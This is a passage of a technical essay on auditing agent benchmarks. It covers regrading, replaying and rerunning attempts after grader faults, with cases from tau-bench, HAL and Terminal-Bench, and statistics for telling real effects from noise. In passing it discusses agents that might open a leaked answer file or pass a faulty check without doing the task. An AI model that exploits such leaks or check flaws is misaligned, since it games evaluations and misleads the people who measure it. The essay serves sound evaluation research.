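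A regrade also needs the right files. Harbor's *Regrade* documentation calls regrading "a predictive feature" because it keeps the recorded work fixed and predicts what the result would have been with the new grader. Harbor does not regrade an attempt unless it saved every file the new grader needs, and it can't yet regrade tasks with several steps. When the agent and grader have separate environments, the grader can examine only the files copied out of the agent's environment, not a running program (Harbor, 2026). If the task was to start a web server, a regrade is possible only if the harness saved evidence of the running server to a file.

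### A database that already contained the solution

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a case where a regrade was impossible but a replay worked. The study used τ-bench, whose reward function checks the agent's final database by computing a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. The function then resets the database, runs the reference solution on it, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. The verdict is correct, but the function never restores the agent's database.

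The benchmark's own runner is unaffected, because it uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness graded each attempt after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the function compared that solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and ended the conversation would pass the database check. Chen attributes the fault to the combination of the benchmark's unsafe side effect and the harness's second reading of the database.

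The fault affected an archive of 4,320 attempts, in which four agents each worked on 30 shop tasks with six models playing the customer, in English and Chinese, three times each. New runs could not have recreated these attempts, because the provider offered neither a working seed nor a frozen version of the models. New runs were also unnecessary, because the fault took effect only after the agents had finished. The final databases were gone, but the harness had saved every tool call, so Chen executed the calls again on a clean database and compared the result with the reference.

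The number of attempts that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The fault had made 1,244 failures count as successes, and it caused no errors in the other direction.

| Agent | Original grading | After replay | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
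| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The loss differed between agents because a fault that turns failures into passes adds most to the scores of agents that fail most often. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first, though its lead over Qwen3.8-Max is small enough to be chance. The loss also varied across tasks, with a median of 19 points and more than 40 points on nine tasks, so subtracting the average error would not have corrected the scores.

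Two checks support the replay. First, in 137 attempts the agent had reached the step limit, so the session never ended normally and the fault never took effect. All 137 received the same verdict in the replay as before. Second, all 33,402 tool replies in the replay matched the recorded ones character for character. This check is especially strong because any difference between the replay's environment and the original would probably have changed at least one reply.

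### Tests for the grader

Chen found the fault by treating the grader as a program that needs tests of its own. The method uses eight checks. Five concern the state of the environment:

- Grading must not change the state it grades.
- Grading the same attempt twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The verdict must not depend on the order in which the harness grades the attempts.
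- If the grader crashes halfway, it must restore the state and report the error.
- After the session ends, the environment must still be as the agent left it.

The other three checks run the grader on cases with a known answer. The grader has to fail an agent that accomplishes nothing, including one that says the right words without making the required changes. It also has to pass the reference solution and accept an alternative spelling that the benchmark allows.

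To test what these checks catch, Chen deliberately put seven classes of defect into three graders, one each for τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial domain. The altered graders included one that never restores the database, one that passes everything, one that ignores the database and one whose verdict depends on the order of grading. Applying 21 defect variants to each of the three graders gave 63 altered graders, 57 of which demonstrably behaved differently from the original. The checks caught 54 of those 57 and raised no false alarm on the repaired grader.

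The three misses were the same variant in each domain, a grader that hides its own crash. The relevant check starts by trying to make the grader crash, detects no crash, and records that it doesn't apply. Since Chen wrote all the defects, 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown faults the checks would find. The result is also weak evidence about other benchmarks. The method failed when Chen tried it on a second, independently built benchmark, because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state from the recorded calls.

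The simplest checks take almost no effort. Grading one finished attempt twice would have exposed the τ-bench fault. Terminal-Bench already requires that the reference solution get full marks and that an agent that does nothing get none. Those two checks alone could miss Chen's fault. If a harness grades each attempt only once, on a fresh database, both get the right grade, and the damage appears only when something reads the database afterwards.

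### Attempts that were never graded

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a harness that graded too rarely, unlike the one in Chen's study, which graded too often. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. Readers could reasonably have concluded that using a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy.

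τ-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent uses a tool that closes it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without waiting for a reply. When it did, the grader never ran and the harness stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

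Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, without running any agent. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. With OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, it rose from 18% to 38%, against 41% for Tool-Calling. The Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, down from eight, but mostly by a few points, which could be due to chance.

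Most of the gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does very little can pass the database check. Liu points out that the same rule had always applied to Tool-Calling, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that the Generalist helped customers as often. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. That smaller rise is better evidence of real successes, because the agent had made the required change in all 23 attempts that now passed.

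Liu also found that the saved trajectories were partly wrong. τ-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it executes. The grader runs the reference solution in the same environment, so its actions go on the list too, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's work. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. 58 records showed the complete correct solution even though the agent had called no tools.

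These records include the grader's actions, so replaying them unchanged executes the answer key. Among records whose solution has at least two steps, a replay of the full list matched the original verdict 70% of the time, and 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Those actions are usually at the end of the record but sometimes in the middle, which complicates removing them. Liu's first analysis, published in September, missed 73 Generalist attempts for this reason, and a correction followed in November.

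The third error at HAL concerned cost. The logging software recorded many model calls twice, once for a wrapper program and once for the call inside it, and HAL added up both. The reported token count was exactly double the true count in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL can correct this by recalculating the totals from the logs, without rerunning agents or grading anything again. Because the error affects some agents and not others, it distorts comparisons of accuracy against cost.

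### Regrades that went wrong

Liu's fourth case is about regrading itself. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command that replays the actions recorded in old trajectories and applies a new version of the grader. Liu tried it on public files from three kinds of customer service, and the results varied widely.

For banking, the maintainers announced that scores would change and published tables from before and after. The new grader changed verdicts only from fail to pass, but this still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A new version also changed what counts as success in 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its release notes listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading changed the verdict on 77 of 800 attempts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5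 points.

The telecom regrade failed. In these tasks the customer also has tools, for example to change settings on a phone. τ²-bench has a "solo" mode in which the agent works alone and uses both its own tools and the customer's. The regrading command detected this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files came from a closely related agent with a slightly different name. For those files, the command built an environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed call to one returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning but continued and produced a score.

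The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A file from the agent with the recognised name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drop. Most people would be suspicious if they saw the old and new scores side by side, but 17% alone looks like the result of a weak agent.

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October the maintainers had reproduced all three from their own archive and added notices to the leaderboard. The notices describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and tell users to remove the grader's actions from the trajectories. The published scores and costs had not changed by 3 November. Liu had also reported the problem in τ²-bench, but by then its maintainers had not replied, and a volunteer's fix was still waiting for approval.

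A regrade therefore needs its own checks, as a new run does. Liu recommends reporting the share of attempts that the grader graded, which would have put "graded 51%" next to the Generalist's 30%. For regrades, Liu recommends naming the exact grader version, publishing the change in each task's result, and stopping with an error if too many tool replies in the replay differ from the recorded ones.

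### When a replay no longer represents the agent

Counting mismatched replies helps catch software errors and also shows whether the recorded actions still represent the agent. They do so only as long as the replay produces the same replies, because each action depends on the replies before it. In the telecom regrade, an agent that had received a "not found" message would probably have tried something else, but the replay could only continue with the next recorded action.

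For this reason, a replay can't repair a fault in a tool the agent used. Suppose a flight-search tool wrongly left out evening flights, and the agent found nothing suitable and transferred the customer to a human. If the evaluator fixes the tool and replays the attempt, the search returns an evening flight, but the next recorded action is still the transfer. The agent fails without having had a chance to book the flight.

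The same limit applies in a milder form to Liu's correction of the Generalist's scores. The replay shows whether the database was right when the agent stopped. If the harness had kept the conversation open until the customer replied, some customers might have made another request, which the agent might have handled well or badly. The 43% is the right score for the conversations that took place, but finding the score for conversations that ended properly would require a rerun.

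## How a rerun under a corrected condition identifies a cause

When only a new run will do, the evaluator ends up with two scores and has to explain the gap between them. In the earlier example, model A scored 62% on the faulty test and 54% after the repair. The 8 points are a sum of three parts:

old score − new score = effect of the fault + effect of everything else that changed + run-to-run noise

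Noise is the easiest part to estimate. Both runs vary, so if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 (1.5 × √2), and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 8 points. The effect of other changes is harder to estimate, because repeating the new run doesn't reduce it. In the weeks between the two runs, the provider may have changed the model, a package may have moved to a new version, or the evaluator may have switched to faster machines. Such changes can also hide the effect of the repair. If the repair lowers an agent's score by 8 points and a model update raises it by 8, the score stays the same.

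*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of a system that writes software, reports that the result of one set of tests changed when the tests ran in a different sandbox (an isolated environment). The new counts of 7 failures, 12 errors and 4 skipped tests matched the baseline exactly. But the records didn't show the baseline's environment or which tests had failed, so the paper concludes only that the sandbox may have contributed.

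### Designing the comparison

The best way to separate the effect of the correction from other changes since the original run is to rerun the faulty test alongside the corrected one, with the same model, packages and machines. Those other changes then affect both versions and drop out of the difference between them. The evaluator should also interleave the two versions in random order. If all the faulty attempts run in the morning and all the corrected ones in the afternoon, a busier server could look like an effect of the correction. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used this design to compare four conditions. They ran all four from each starting point as a block, put the blocks in random order, and balanced the order of the conditions within them.

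The original and corrected versions should differ only in the fault being tested. The update from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 corrected several kinds of fault at once. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 57% had instructions that didn't match the grader, 43% depended on outside software or web content that had changed, and 29% had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one defect.) A difference in scores between the two versions therefore reflects all the repairs together. Measuring the effect of the memory limits alone would require a third version that corrected only those.

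Correcting the instructions can easily introduce a second change, because any new wording may affect the agent. On the three models in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording the prompts changed results about 11, 16 and 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompts. An evaluator who adds a missing file path should therefore leave every other sentence unchanged. Even irrelevant text can affect results. Pakhomov and colleagues tested a note of matched length with no useful information, which made no detectable difference on one benchmark but raised one model's success rate by 6.7 points on another.

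The evaluator can control the comparison more tightly when the fault is in a tool. *AgentCheck* (2026) records every tool response during a clean run, then reruns the agent with one of those responses replaced by a faulty one. This isolates the changed response as long as the agent makes the same requests as in the clean run.

The trajectories show whether the comparison tested what the evaluator intended. They may show that the repair never took effect, for example because the harness loaded an old copy of the task, or that the fault was too rare to explain the result. If the agent opened a leaked answer file in 3 of 100 attempts, removing the file can lower the score by at most 3 points, unless the file also influenced attempts in which the agent never opened it. An 8-point fall would then need another explanation.

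Tasks that the fault could not have touched provide a further check. In this invented example, the fault affected 40 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator has only an old run of the faulty test to compare with:

| | Solved in faulty test | Solved in corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks with the fault | 28 | 18 |
| 60 tasks without it | 33 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 48 |

The total fell by 13 points, but the unaffected tasks also got worse, by 3 out of 60, or 5%. The same decline on the affected tasks would be 2 out of 40, which leaves 8 of their 10 lost passes, or 8 of the 13 points, attributable to the fault. This calculation assumes that the other changes had the same effect on both groups, which may be wrong if one group is harder or uses more memory. The estimate is also noisy because it combines four uncertain numbers.

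Tasks that the original fault did not affect can also show when a repair causes new failures. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to repair the software around a model. They warn that a repair may remove one recurring failure but introduce others elsewhere, so their system checks each repair for new failures before accepting it.

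Finally, the evaluator can put only the fault back into the corrected test. Rerunning the old version is less informative because the repair may have changed other things too. If the score returns to its old level when only the fault is restored, those other changes are unlikely to explain the difference. Chen did this for the τ-bench fault that had left the reference solution in the database. An artificial attempt in which the agent changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check with the old grading code and failed it with the repaired code. One attempt was enough because the grader is deterministic. With an agent's score, the evaluator needs enough runs to tell whether the effect has returned or the change is noise.

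### Which attempts to rerun

Rerunning only the attempts that look wrong can change the score substantially even if the fault had no effect. An evaluator may be tempted to do this because rerunning a whole benchmark is expensive.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. In the first run it solves 60 and fails 40. The evaluator suspects that a flaky server caused some of the failures and reruns all 40 failed tasks. The agent solves 24 of them (60%), which raises the combined score to 84%. The score rose only because the agent had a second chance at every task it failed, so reporting 84% as pass@1 would actually be reporting its pass@2 (1 − 0.4²).

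Rerunning only successes causes the opposite error. Suppose 20 of the 60 passes are suspect because the agent could have opened an answer file. The evaluator deletes the file and reruns those 20 tasks. With a 60% chance of success on each task, the agent solves 12 and fails 8, so the score falls from 60% to 52%. The leak would appear to have added 8 points, even if the agent had never opened the file.

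Both examples show *regression to the mean*. When a group is chosen for its extreme results, some of those results are due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the bias smaller. If the agent has a 90% chance of passing half the tasks and a 30% chance of passing the other half, its average is still 60%, but most of its passes come from the easier half. It repeats 75% of its passes, so if 20 passed tasks are rerun, 5 fail on average instead of 8. In general, the share of passes that an agent repeats is its pass^2 divided by its pass@1. An evaluator who already has several runs of the same test can therefore estimate how many passes would become failures even if nothing were repaired.

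The simplest way to avoid the bias is to choose tasks by whether the fault could have affected them, regardless of whether the agent passed. In the leak example, the evaluator would rerun every task where the agent could have accessed the file, including those it failed, and would also rerun the faulty versions of those tasks for comparison. If only suspicious passes can be rerun, the evaluator can restore the file for half of the new attempts and compare the two halves. Regression to the mean will lower the pass rate in both halves, so only the difference between them is evidence about the leak.

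Some attempts need replacing because they failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a server crash. *Async-RBench* (2026) reruns an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score, and keeps the task, model and settings the same. It never reruns an attempt because of a low score or picks the best of several valid attempts. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule and records each rerun beside the attempt it replaces, so readers can check how often reruns happened and for which agents.

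Such rules depend on deciding what caused a crash. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, excludes attempts interrupted by a failure of an outside service, but scores attempts in which the agent ran out of memory through its own actions. Excluding those too would have inflated the scores of agents that use memory carelessly.

Selection can also inflate a score when an evaluator tries several ways of fixing a harness and keeps the one that scores highest. If four fixes are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in systems where a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better. When the systems chose between versions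 on the same 16 questions each time, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate of the gain could still be off by about 6 points.

### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a fault had no effect, but an evaluator plans to call it harmful if the corrected test scores at least 3 points lower than the faulty one. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, one pair of runs has about an 8% chance of producing that result. An evaluator who runs up to five pairs, stopping at the first 3-point fall, has a 34% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. A developer who hopes the fault was harmless and stops as soon as two scores agree introduces the opposite bias.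 Each run may be valid, but choosing when to stop based on the results biases the conclusion.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should commit publicly to their methods before collecting data, as many psychologists now do. The paper covers experiments that treat models like human participants, in which another trial may cost pennies and readers can't detect unreported trials. To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the model version, the retry limits and the treatment of malformed responses beforehand, and disclose how many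 prompts they had already tried.

The plan for a clean rerun can be short, but it should name the tasks, the number of runs in each condition, the failures that count as infrastructure faults, and the difference that would count as an effect. Software can help enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program that ran the experiment would not start unless the plan matched the committed copy byte for byte. The rules also barred rerunning a valid result to get a better one. When one part of the experiment kept failing for technical reasons, the researchers wrote down before the fifth attempt that it would be the last. It failed, and they reported the result as missing.

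A plan made in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing among several reasonable designs after seeing which one gives the preferred answer. It doesn't make a design good, since an evaluator who commits to rerunning only the 40 failures will still get 84%.

### When a correction changes the test

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a rerun in which the correction first removed a fault and then changed what the test measured. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

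The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

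Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap at all, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. The tight limits were therefore causing errors, but relaxing them to 3x didn't change the success rate by more than the noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

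Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from agents using the extra resources to solve tasks in ways that were not possible before. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The success rate rose by 6 points in total from 1x to no cap, partly because the test had become easier for agents that use the first approach.

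This makes it hard to say which setting is the corrected one. Strict limits reward efficient work, while generous limits reward agents that make good use of resources, and Anthropic considers both legitimate to test. It advises setting the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of 3x met that condition, though the difference between 1x and 3x may still have been as much as 2 points, which the experiment could not distinguish from chance.

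The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which is expected because those tasks need less memory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 and found gains of 5 to 10 points across models. Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that agents solved reliably once they had enough time. That comparison changed two limits at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

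### Why repeating a faulty pipeline repeats its error

Researchers often test a surprising result by repeating the experiment on new data. This protects against luck, but it can't reveal a fault present in every repetition. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) begins with such a case. An automated search for better settings had found that a second call to a small language model, trained on the biology of ageing, recovered many answers when the first call had used up its token limit. The improvement held up on a second set of questions.

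An audit later found that the program had been sending the model the correct answer to every question, presented as the model's own earlier reply. The second set of questions had the same fault because it had gone through the same program. Token counts exposed the leak, since the server had received more tokens than the researchers' own copy of each request contained, and the difference was the length of the answer. The audit also showed that the original settings had cut the model off before it could answer, so the second call had helped mainly by producing an answer at all.

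Xu and Chen then tested how generally this happens. They put six defects into a working pipeline one at a time and compared each faulty version with a clean one on two separate samples of questions. They chose the analysis beforehand. They counted a defect as reproduced if it shifted accuracy by more than 5 points in the same direction on both samples and the two shifts were within 5 points of each other. The models answered single questions and did not act as agents, but the same logic applies to agents.

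Of the 20 combinations of defect and model that could be evaluated, 9 met this standard, 4 failed it and 7 were inconclusive. Seven of the nine successes are weak evidence, because the design largely determined the size of the shift. For example, one defect scored every unreadable answer as "A", which raises accuracy by exactly the share of questions where the answer is unreadable and "A" is correct. The other two successes are more informative and involved a rule that filled in some reference answers wrongly. The rule lowered one model's accuracy by 14.5 points on the first sample and 14.8 on the second, and another's by 9.7 and 9.0. A researcher who saw only the two faulty scores might have trusted them more because they agreed.

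Nine out of 20 is therefore not an estimate of how often faults survive repetition, since some defects failed the standard because they barely affected that model, and several inconclusive results came from small samples. The study does show that agreement between two runs of the same pipeline is no evidence that the pipeline is sound. A clean rerun can reveal the error because it changes the pipeline, but only after someone has found the fault.

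Xu and Chen tried several methods of finding faults and also ran them on seven clean pipelines to count false alarms. Comparing token counts raised no false alarms. Comparing accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the same answer raised three. One rule for inspecting the inputs flagged all seven pipelines, so it could not tell good pipelines from bad ones.

### Cleaning both the history and the environment

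If a fault occurs an hour into a long task, the evaluator may want to repair the damage and let the agent continue rather than start again. But the fault has left traces in both the agent's history (its trajectory so far) and the environment, and correcting only one makes them contradict each other.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured the effects of such contradictions. They saved agents' histories and environments partway through a task, edited one or the other, and let a second model take over. They first checked that the saved states worked properly by restoring several copies of each and running the same fixed sequence of actions from every copy. The copies gave the same final result for all 200 states on one benchmark and all 20 on the other. An evaluator can test any reset procedure in the same way.

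On the first benchmark, agents fill in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers selected 319 moments at which an agent had already entered a wrong value, and they left that value in the environment in every condition. With the history unedited, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. It got 44% right when the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value. When they instead left the mistake visible and added a truthful note with the correct value, it got 66% right, compared with 51% when the note contained no information.

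On the second benchmark, agents operate everyday applications such as email. The researchers stopped each agent just after it had changed a database. They kept or undid the change, and separately made the history report that it had succeeded or failed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
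|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 28% | 45% |
| Change kept | 49% | 38% |

The results in the two cells with an accurate history are close, at 45% and 49%. An evaluator who resets the database but keeps the conversation gets the 28% result, because the agent relies on a record of work that the reset erased. If the history reports failure but the change remains, the agent may make the change again. In tasks where the change had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of attempts, compared with 4% when the history correctly reported success.

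Some of these effects may have other causes. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often a plain confirmation. On the grid task, 71% of attempts reached the step limit, and the true and false edits differed in where they appeared and who seemed to have written them. The researchers also chose the errors, so the figures don't measure how often contradictions arise in practice. The safest way to do a clean rerun is to restart the whole attempt with an empty history and a fresh environment. If that requires too many resources, the evaluator should restore the history and environment from the same moment before the fault.

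### Why the result is not a ranking

Model B's score on the corrected test is still unknown and can't be inferred from A's result, because the same fault can affect two models very differently. In Xu and Chen's experiment, sending the correct answer with each question raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the first sample by 43 points and that of two smaller models by 14 and 10. The accuracy of the model trained on ageing fell by 5 points, which may be due to chance.

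The effects of changing time limits are just as uneven. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, raising the limit from half to full added 11.1 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 10.0 for its Opus model, but 5.6 for OpenAI's Astra and 4.0 for Sol. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer limit on Terminal-Bench closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running the same model, GPT-5.4. Most of that gap had come from a difference in speed.

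It might seem possible to estimate the missing scores from agents that somebody did test on both versions. For Buchanan and colleagues' 19 agents, the line that best fits the scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 is:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

The trend line predicts a score of 59.3% on the new version for an agent that scored 55% on the old one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line and climbed three places in the ranking, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold fell below the line. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when the tasks have no faults. The line fits the group well, but its errors for individual agents are larger than many of the score gaps that determine their ranking.

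The choice of which agent to rerun adds another bias, because evaluators usually look for faults where a result seems odd. Suppose 16 equally good agents get one run each, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The top score will on average be about 2.7 points too high. An evaluator who finds it suspicious fixes a harmless fault and reruns only that agent. The new score is not inflated on average, while the other 15 agents keep their original scores. On average, about seven of them will now rank above the rerun agent, even though the repair had no effect.

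## How many runs a conclusion needs

An evaluator can estimate run-to-run noise in advance and use the estimate to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. The evaluator can also work out when extra runs stop helping because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

### Two kinds of variance

Let p_i be the agent's chance of solving task i. A single attempt scores 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). This is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Averaging K independent attempts at each task divides the variance by K, and averaging the results of n tasks divides it by n as well. The resulting score has an *attempt variance* of E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK), where E is the average over tasks.

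If the tasks are a sample from a larger pool of similar work, a different sample might have been easier or harder. The average of n randomly drawn chances has a variance of Var(p_i)/n, where Var(p_i) measures how much the agent's chances differ from task to task. Call this the *task variance*. Luck in the attempts is unrelated to luck in the draw of tasks, so the two add up:

variance of the score = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK)

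Extra attempts reduce only the attempt variance, while extra tasks reduce both.

If a benchmark has 500 tasks with one attempt at each, and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is 0.10, the attempt variance is 0.10/500 = 0.0002 and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. That is close to the 1.5 points typical of the SWE-bench Verified runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. The difference between two such runs has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is 2.0 points and its 95% margin is about 3.9 points (1.96 × 2.0). A 3-point fall after a repair is within that margin.

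Now suppose this agent's average score is 50%. One attempt at a randomly drawn task is then a coin flip with a variance of 0.25. Attempts account for 0.10 of that, so Var(p_i) is 0.15. The 95% margins on the agent's score are:

| Runs | For these 500 tasks | For tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 | ±3.5 |
| 100 | ±0.3 | ±3.4 |

The two columns match Milletarì and Kundu's distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider population of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, uses the terms *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* for the same distinction. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

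A diagnosis can need less data than a ranking for a statistical reason. A diagnosis concerns only the tasks in the test, so its uncertainty comes only from variance between attempts at the same task, which the evaluator can average out as far as the budget allows. Because a ranking usually concerns a whole kind of work, variance between tasks adds to its uncertainty.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If a model update or an overloaded server affects a whole run, scores will vary by more than the formula predicts.

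### Aiming at the affected tasks

Suppose a leaked answer file raises an agent's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 on 20 of the 500 tasks. The agent then solves 8 more tasks on average, which adds 1.6 points to its total score. Comparing one run with the file to one without it would usually miss this effect, because the difference between two scores has a margin of error of 3.9 points. Detecting the effect reliably from total scores would take about 13 runs with the file and 13 without it, or 13,000 attempts in total.

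The evaluator could instead run only the 20 affected tasks, ten times with the file and ten times without. That takes 400 attempts, fewer than a single run of the benchmark. The agent should succeed in about 180 of 200 attempts with the file and 100 of 200 without it, a difference of 40 points with a margin of error of about 8. The other 480 tasks could only add noise, because the leak did not affect them.

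As in any partial rerun, the evaluator has to choose tasks by their exposure to the fault, not by their results, and should include any task that may have been exposed. Adding 20 tasks unaffected by the leak would halve the average difference to 20 points, which would still be clear with ten attempts per task, whereas leaving out exposed tasks could hide the effect.

Extra attempts at tasks with mixed results do most to sharpen the estimate of a total score, since a task with a settled outcome has no attempt variance. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Those 16 would be the wrong set to choose for a diagnosis, because a leak can turn a task the agent never solves into one it always solves, and that task looks stable in repeated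 runs of either version.

### Counting the verdicts that changed

Evaluators often have just one run of each version. Comparing the two runs task by task still gives more information than comparing their totals. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 14 go from pass to fail after the repair, 6 go from fail to pass, and 80 keep the same result. The score drops by 8 points.

If the repair had no effect, a pass followed by a fail has probability p_i(1 − p_i) on task i, and so does a fail followed by a pass. Each changed verdict was therefore equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The chance that 20 fair coins split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is:

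p = 2 × [C(20, 14) + C(20, 15) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2^20 = 0.12

Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold. For a split of 15 to 5, the figure would have been 4%. This calculation is called the sign test, or the exact form of McNemar's test.

With E[p_i(1 − p_i)] at 0.10, two identically configured runs of 100 tasks would differ on 2 × 100 × 0.10 = 20 verdicts on average, so the 20 changes alone don't show that the repair had an effect. Only the imbalance between the two directions of change is evidence of one.

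Pairing narrows the margin of error considerably. If the score fell from 60% to 52%, treating the two runs as unrelated samples of tasks gives a 95% margin of 13.7 points on the difference. Comparing the runs task by task reduces the margin to 8.6 points, because both runs faced the same easy and hard tasks. With several attempts per task, the evaluator can average the per-task differences in success rate and calculate the margin from their spread. That margin is a little too wide for a claim about these tasks alone, since part of the spread comes from real differences in how much the repair affected each task.

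### Runs needed to find a given difference

Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs per agent a comparison of total scores needs:

runs per agent ≥ 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the evaluator wants to detect. Setting z_α/2 to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives the comparison a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ if it exists. The factor of 2 is needed because both agents' scores vary.

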